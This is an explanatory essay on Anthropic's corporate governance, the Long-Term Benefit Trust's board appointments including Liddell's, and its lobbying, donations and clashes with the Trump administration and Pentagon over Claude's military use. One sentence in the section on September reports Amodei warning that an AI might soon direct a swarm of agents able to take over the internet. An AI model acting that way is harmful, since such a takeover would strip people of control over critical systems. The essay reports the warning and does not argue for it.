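Most companies let stockholders elect the whole board. When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round, it changed its charter to create Class T stock for the Long-Term Benefit Trust alone. The stock carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect directors. According to Anthropic, the trust has five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and its rules insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

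When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had elected him, only that stockholders and the trust both elect directors. The answer can be inferred from a later appointment. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic said that the trust had appointed him and that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority. It named seven directors, so the trust must have chosen at least four.

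According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, holders of common stock elected two of the seven directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The other four are Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps and Liddell, and the trust can only have had a majority if it chose all of them. It had three of six directors once Liddell joined, and four of seven once Narasimhan did. By elimination, loops also concluded that the trust chose Liddell.

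The company's share prospectus fits this conclusion. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, the trust generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. Someone in Liddell's position therefore depends on the trustees for his seat, and Dario Amodei could not simply dismiss him for being too friendly to the administration or for failing to win it over.

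There were at least three trustees when Liddell joined: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Fontaine; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. According to Anthropic, Cuéllar had become a trustee that January. He had also co-led California's Frontier AI Working Group, the experts Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047. This group was unlikely to choose a director mainly as a favour to Trump.

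The trustees may still have chosen someone whom management suggested. Daniela Amodei described Liddell's experience as "exactly what we seek on our board", and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the trust regularly advises the company's leaders on major decisions. The trust also had a voting agreement with the company. It was still unpublished in early October, and loops thought it might limit whom the trust could appoint.

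The trust soon lost its majority in practice when Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, which left three directors from the trust and three elected by stockholders. If the two groups split evenly, the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

The share offering changed the balance again by giving Anthropic's founders a special share with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust takes charge once enough founders have left. Liddell has one vote on a board where the founders and the trustees hold most of the power.

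The trustees who elected Liddell can have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the company pays its directors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, listed director pay among the subjects of the contracts filed with the prospectus.

### Goodwill or a share offering?

Anthropic may have appointed Liddell to win goodwill from the Trump administration, or because it wanted an experienced finance director before selling shares to the public. The Washington Examiner emphasized politics, calling Liddell a "policy heavyweight" in its headline and then recounting the quarrel with Sacks. Bloomberg Law led with his record in finance and mentioned the White House afterwards.

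Later events support the financial explanation. On 1 June, three and a half months after Liddell joined, Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The shares began trading on 19 November. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX had set in June. A company planning a sale on that scale would want a director who had done one before.

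It would also need an audit committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, requires one with at least three independent directors, including one with experience in finance or something comparable. Hastings and Narasimhan had both run large public companies and could probably have met the experience requirement. But Liddell had been responsible for the accounts at three companies, and none of the other directors had a similar background.

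Liddell would have been a plausible choice, though not the only one, even if he had never worked for Trump. The General Motors offering was more than fifteen years old by then, and plenty of finance chiefs had taken technology companies public more recently. His time in government probably helped him stand out.

Anthropic sells to the government and expects governments to regulate it, so a director who knows how the White House makes policy would be useful under any president. Liddell's work on transitions is also relevant to both parties, because it concerns how new administrations get started. His appointment therefore needn't mean that Anthropic wanted goodwill from Trump in particular.

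If Anthropic mainly wanted an envoy, a board seat was an odd way to get one, since outside directors usually have other jobs and meet only a few times a year. The government relations post that Anthropic nearly gave to a Republican in June 2025 would have suited an envoy much better. In August 2026 the company created another such post, and Cuéllar left the trust to become its first chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he took over while the company was dealing with a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls. Anthropic gave its main diplomatic job to a full-time employee, and it did not pick a Republican with ties to Trump.

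A board seat can still have value as a gesture. The board had only seven seats, and giving one to a former Trump official is harder to dismiss than hiring another lobbyist. Liddell also joined a day after Anthropic announced a $20 million political donation, and during its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. That timing looks political, but companies usually spend months looking for a director, so the exact date is probably weak evidence of why Anthropic chose him.

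The share offering better explains why Anthropic wanted a director with Liddell's skills in early 2026. His White House experience may well explain why it chose him over another former finance chief. Goodwill was probably a secondary benefit. The appointment did not quiet critics such as Sacks, who was complaining about Anthropic's Biden hires again in March.

There is no public evidence that Liddell has dealt with officials on Anthropic's behalf, but that is only a weak reason to think he hasn't. US lobbying law doesn't require people to register if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the time they work for a client, so a director could occasionally call the White House without leaving a public record.

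## Lobbyists, donations and envoys, and how the administration responded

Besides Liddell, Anthropic had other people who could contact the White House. By 2026 it employed lobbyists from both parties, paid political consultants, funded a campaign group and sent its founders to Washington. Lobbyists take specific requests to officials and members of Congress, and must disclose their clients and the issues they lobby on. Consultants advise on whom to approach and what to say, often without registering as lobbyists. Donations help elect members of Congress, who can change the law but don't run the Pentagon. Only Anthropic's leaders could change what the company was offering the government.

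### Lobbyists

Mary Croghan, the Republican lobbyist on Anthropic's staff in May 2025, had worked at the housing department and in the White House during Trump's first administration, according to LegiList, a site that compiles lobbying disclosures. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists seven in-house lobbyists. Three of them, Croghan, Leah Graham and Jared Powell, had worked for Republicans, and another three, Benjamin Merkel, Justin Maturo and Brian Peters, had worked for Democrats. The seventh, Anthony Cimino, had worked for a House committee.

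The company also hired outside firms. Aquia Group, founded by Republican lobbyists, had worked for it since March 2023. Continental Strategy, another Republican firm, joined in May 2025, during the fight over the state-law moratorium, and received $180,000 over the following months, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. Anthropic also paid Democratic firms, including Tower 19 and Avenue Solutions.

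Anthropic hired two more lobbying firms soon after attacks from the administration. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* took effect on 1 November 2025, less than three weeks after Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. The firm's six lobbyists on the account included Patrick Clifton, a former special assistant to Trump, and Mike Chappell, who had worked for Roger Wicker, now chair of the Senate committee that oversees the Pentagon. Legis1 wrote that Fierce would give Anthropic access to senior Republicans and that the firm's connections in both parties would add to Anthropic's credibility. In March 2026, as the Pentagon blacklisted the company, Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, where White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was once a lobbyist.

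The table shows what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying. LegiList has the figures up to March 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported the next quarter's.

| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $100,000 | $360,000 | $1,560,000 |
| April to June | $150,000 | $920,000 | $1,970,000 |
| July to September | $220,000 | $1,010,000 | About $2.4 million (estimate) |
| October to December | $250,000 | $840,000 | Report due in January 2027 |

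The estimate that Anthropic spent about $2.4 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 assumes that its share of a combined total stayed the same. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an article by the government watchdog POGO, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter. This was up 23% from the previous quarter, when Anthropic accounted for roughly a third of the three companies' spending.

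The Washington Examiner published higher totals, including $1.1 million for the last quarter of 2025. It probably added the outside firms' reports to Anthropic's own. That would count some money twice, because a company's total is supposed to include what it pays outside firms. The newspaper also placed a 511% increase in Trump's second term, but measured it from early 2024, when Biden was president.

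Anthropic's lobbying spending more than doubled in the spring of 2025, when the moratorium was before Congress. It fell in the quarter when Sacks made his accusation, then nearly doubled in early 2026 during the dispute with the Pentagon. This suggests that Anthropic spent more when it faced a specific government decision than when it faced criticism. It still spent much less than the largest technology companies, such as Meta, which spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

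The Pentagon dispute also shows up in the subjects Anthropic's lobbyists reported. In early 2026 they talked to lawmakers about defence procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy", according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The next quarter's filing lists the same subjects and two bills on military AI. It lists contacts with both houses of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, but not the Pentagon. Executives and lawyers may have kept talking to the Pentagon, but the registered lobbyists evidently sought help elsewhere.

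Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* reported that Anthropic was also tripling its policy team and opening a permanent office in Washington in the spring of 2026.

### A consultant from Trump's press office

Harrison Fields was Trump's deputy press secretary from January to August 2025. In April 2026, The Daily Beast's *Trump’s MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* reported that he had been consulting for Anthropic. Fields said he was not on the company's staff and did not lobby for it.

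Accounts differ on when Fields started working with Anthropic. PunchUp, the newsletter that broke the story, said he had been a consultant since 2025. Anthropic reportedly confirmed that he had worked with it since 2024. If the earlier date is right and the work was continuous, Fields was working with Anthropic while he spoke for the White House, which would raise a conflict of interest. He might have stopped during his government service, or the earlier date might be a mistake. A start after August 2025 would fit his career better, but no public document establishes when he began.

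Fields had handled press strategy for several departments, including the Treasury, so he could tell Anthropic how its statements would sound to Trump's staff. That might have been useful after Clark's essay provoked Sacks.

### Political money

On 12 February 2026, the day before it announced Liddell's appointment to the board, Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. An opposing super PAC, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year to elect supporters of lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A super PAC can spend without limit on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Anthropic gave a second $20 million in late July, as Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*,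 bringing its total to less than a third of Leading the Future's planned budget.

Public First Action supports candidates from both parties. The Republicans it backs include Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Marsha Blackburn, who had helped remove the moratorium from Trump's bill. Backing Blackburn made sense for Anthropic, which wanted AI rules, but was unlikely to please the White House, which had wanted the moratorium.

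According to Earle, the group also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Alex Bores, a Democratic New York state legislator who lost to another Democrat. Some members of Congress suspected Anthropic of using safety to shut out competitors, much as Sacks had charged. Earle also pointed out that Reed Hastings, who sits on Anthropic's board with Liddell, had given more than $20 million to Democrats with his wife. A Republican judging Anthropic's politics by its board could therefore have given Hastings more weight than Liddell.

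On 3 April, Anthropic also registered AnthroPAC, an employee-funded committee that supports candidates in both parties. Unlike a super PAC, it can give money directly to candidates, but federal law limits it to a few thousand dollars per candidate in each election. Amodei himself gave $1 million to a super PAC that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). None of these gifts went to Trump's own political committees. The money bought support for regulation in Congress and probably gave the White House another reason to be annoyed with the company.

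### The founders as envoys

Amodei went to Washington himself on 4 December 2025 and met administration officials and senators from both parties. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that they discussed AI policy and export controls, and that Amodei emphasized American leadership in AI, a goal he shared with Trump. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also in Washington that week, arguing against the chip restrictions Amodei wanted, and he met with Trump. Amodei did not meet the president one-on-one until nearly ten months later.

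From June 2026, Anthropic also relied on Tom Brown, another co-founder, to deal with the administration. He had not been the public face of the company's earlier quarrels, and as a founder he had more authority than a hired lobbyist.

### The break with the Pentagon

The administration took its harshest action against Anthropic two weeks after Liddell joined the board. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In the last week of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to agree to the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

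In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused, arguing that existing law had not caught up with AI surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He accepted that they might one day be essential to national defence, but said today's AI was too unreliable to control them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make it more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

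The disagreement was partly about who should decide. Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions and said his company had never objected to a particular operation. But he wanted two limits written into the contract, and the Pentagon didn't think a supplier should be able to rule out uses the law allowed. Even people who share Amodei's worry about surveillance may be uneasy about a private company setting limits for an elected government.

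The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It had also threatened to force the company to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

Shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. After it passed, Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon formally notified the company on 5 March that the designation was "effective immediately", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon relied on two laws written to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was the first American company it had designated, Quartz (2026) reported. The decision was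 also awkward for the military because, until shortly before, Anthropic had supplied the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

National security, business and technology figures from both parties, all outside the government, wrote to the leaders of the congressional armed services committees to object to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation published the letter as *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic filed two lawsuits in March, alleging illegal retaliation. A federal judge in California blocked the government-wide ban that month, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's blacklisting.

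### From Mythos to dinner with Trump

Relations with the rest of the government improved in April. Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The Treasury wanted access, partly because it feared hackers with similar tools could break into the financial system. Some intelligence agencies and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency were already testing it.

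That month Amodei met Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* reported that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with other departments. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", but one official told Axios that Anthropic was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government" and that the approach was working.

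The improvement didn't protect Anthropic for long. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which took its models offline and left it rushing to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The government lifted the controls, which covered the Mythos and Fable models, after Anthropic added more safeguards. Trump also softened his tone toward the company that month.

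In September Amodei said the AI industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that within six to twelve months an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. Trump spent weeks dismissing the idea. A memo attacking Amodei and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close links to AI safety, appeared the same month.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August the California court had ruled that a parallel designation under the other law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. After the two rulings, the Pentagon could go on removing Claude from its systems.

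Two days after the appeals ruling, Trump told reporters he was having dinner with Amodei at 10 p.m. (Finley, 2026, *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate*). *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that it was their first one-on-one meeting. Trump still did not share Amodei's view. Hours before, he had said of AI, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win'" (Constantin, 2026, *Let's go and let's win*).

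In October Trump said that he liked Amodei, but the legal dispute continued. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### Did the outreach work?

Before the April meeting, Axios' *Anthropic's peace talks* noted that Anthropic had hired "key Trumpworld consultants" and predicted a deal. Five months later the company and the Pentagon were still in court. Anthropic's Republican ties had also failed to stop the administration from blacklisting it, although by the end of February it had Croghan, Continental, Fierce, Liddell and its advisory council.

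Demand for Mythos explains the April improvement in relations better than Anthropic's outreach to Republicans does. Treasury and other agencies wanted the model, and one official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. If the outreach had won over the administration as a whole, the Pentagon should have softened too. Relations improved mostly with departments that wanted something from Anthropic and had no contract dispute with it.

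The courts made the improvement easier. In March, the California judge put on hold Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude. Treasury could hardly have arranged to use a new Anthropic model while that order was in force. But court victories can't explain the September dinner, which took place two days after Anthropic lost in court.

Sacks's departure from his White House post in March also fits the timing. It removed a persistent critic from the administration, though he kept attacking the company from outside. But Trump and Hegseth, who had imposed the ban and the designation, were still in office. Sacks's absence also did not prevent the Commerce Department's export controls, which came about three months after he left.

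The effect of changing negotiators is harder to assess. Brown took on his role in June, and the government lifted the export controls soon afterwards. But Anthropic also added safeguards, which gave the government a reason to lift them whoever was negotiating. Brown may have helped the two sides reach that arrangement. There was less room for a deal in the February dispute, because Amodei had publicly ruled out the concession the Pentagon wanted.

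The outreach may still have helped Anthropic get meetings. A Trump adviser told Axios that the dispute had become such a problem that it went up to Wiles, who would "hear Dario out". Consultants who knew her could have encouraged that, and a former colleague at Ballard could have reached her easily. But there is little sign that the outreach changed any decision, and the most important one, the Pentagon's designation, stayed in place.

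### Too late or too convenient?

One criticism of Anthropic is that it should have courted Trump much earlier. In the first three months of his second term, it spent $360,000 on lobbying, while OpenAI spent $560,000. Anthropic passed over a Republican for its top government relations job that June, and Amodei first dined with Trump about twenty months into the term. If the two men had known each other, Trump might have heard Amodei's side before Hegseth's deadline passed.

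Better relations with the administration earlier on might have made the dispute less bitter. They probably wouldn't have settled it, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two limits that the company considered matters of principle. Anthropic would still have had to give way or lose the contract, though it might have avoided the supply-chain label and the government-wide ban.

Others see the late Republican hires as opportunism. The timing supports that view, since Anthropic hired Fierce after Sacks's attack and Ballard as the Pentagon blacklisted it. A company that had employed so many of Biden's officials could look as though it turned to Republicans only when it needed them. But Aquia had worked for Anthropic since 2023, when Biden was president, and companies in Washington routinely hire people who know whoever is in power.

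The charge is less serious because Anthropic didn't change its policies on the main disputes to please Trump. It kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and lost its Pentagon business as a result. It also gave $40 million to a group backing candidates who wanted the kind of AI rules the White House opposed. Amodei was publicly asking for a slowdown in the same month he had dinner with Trump.
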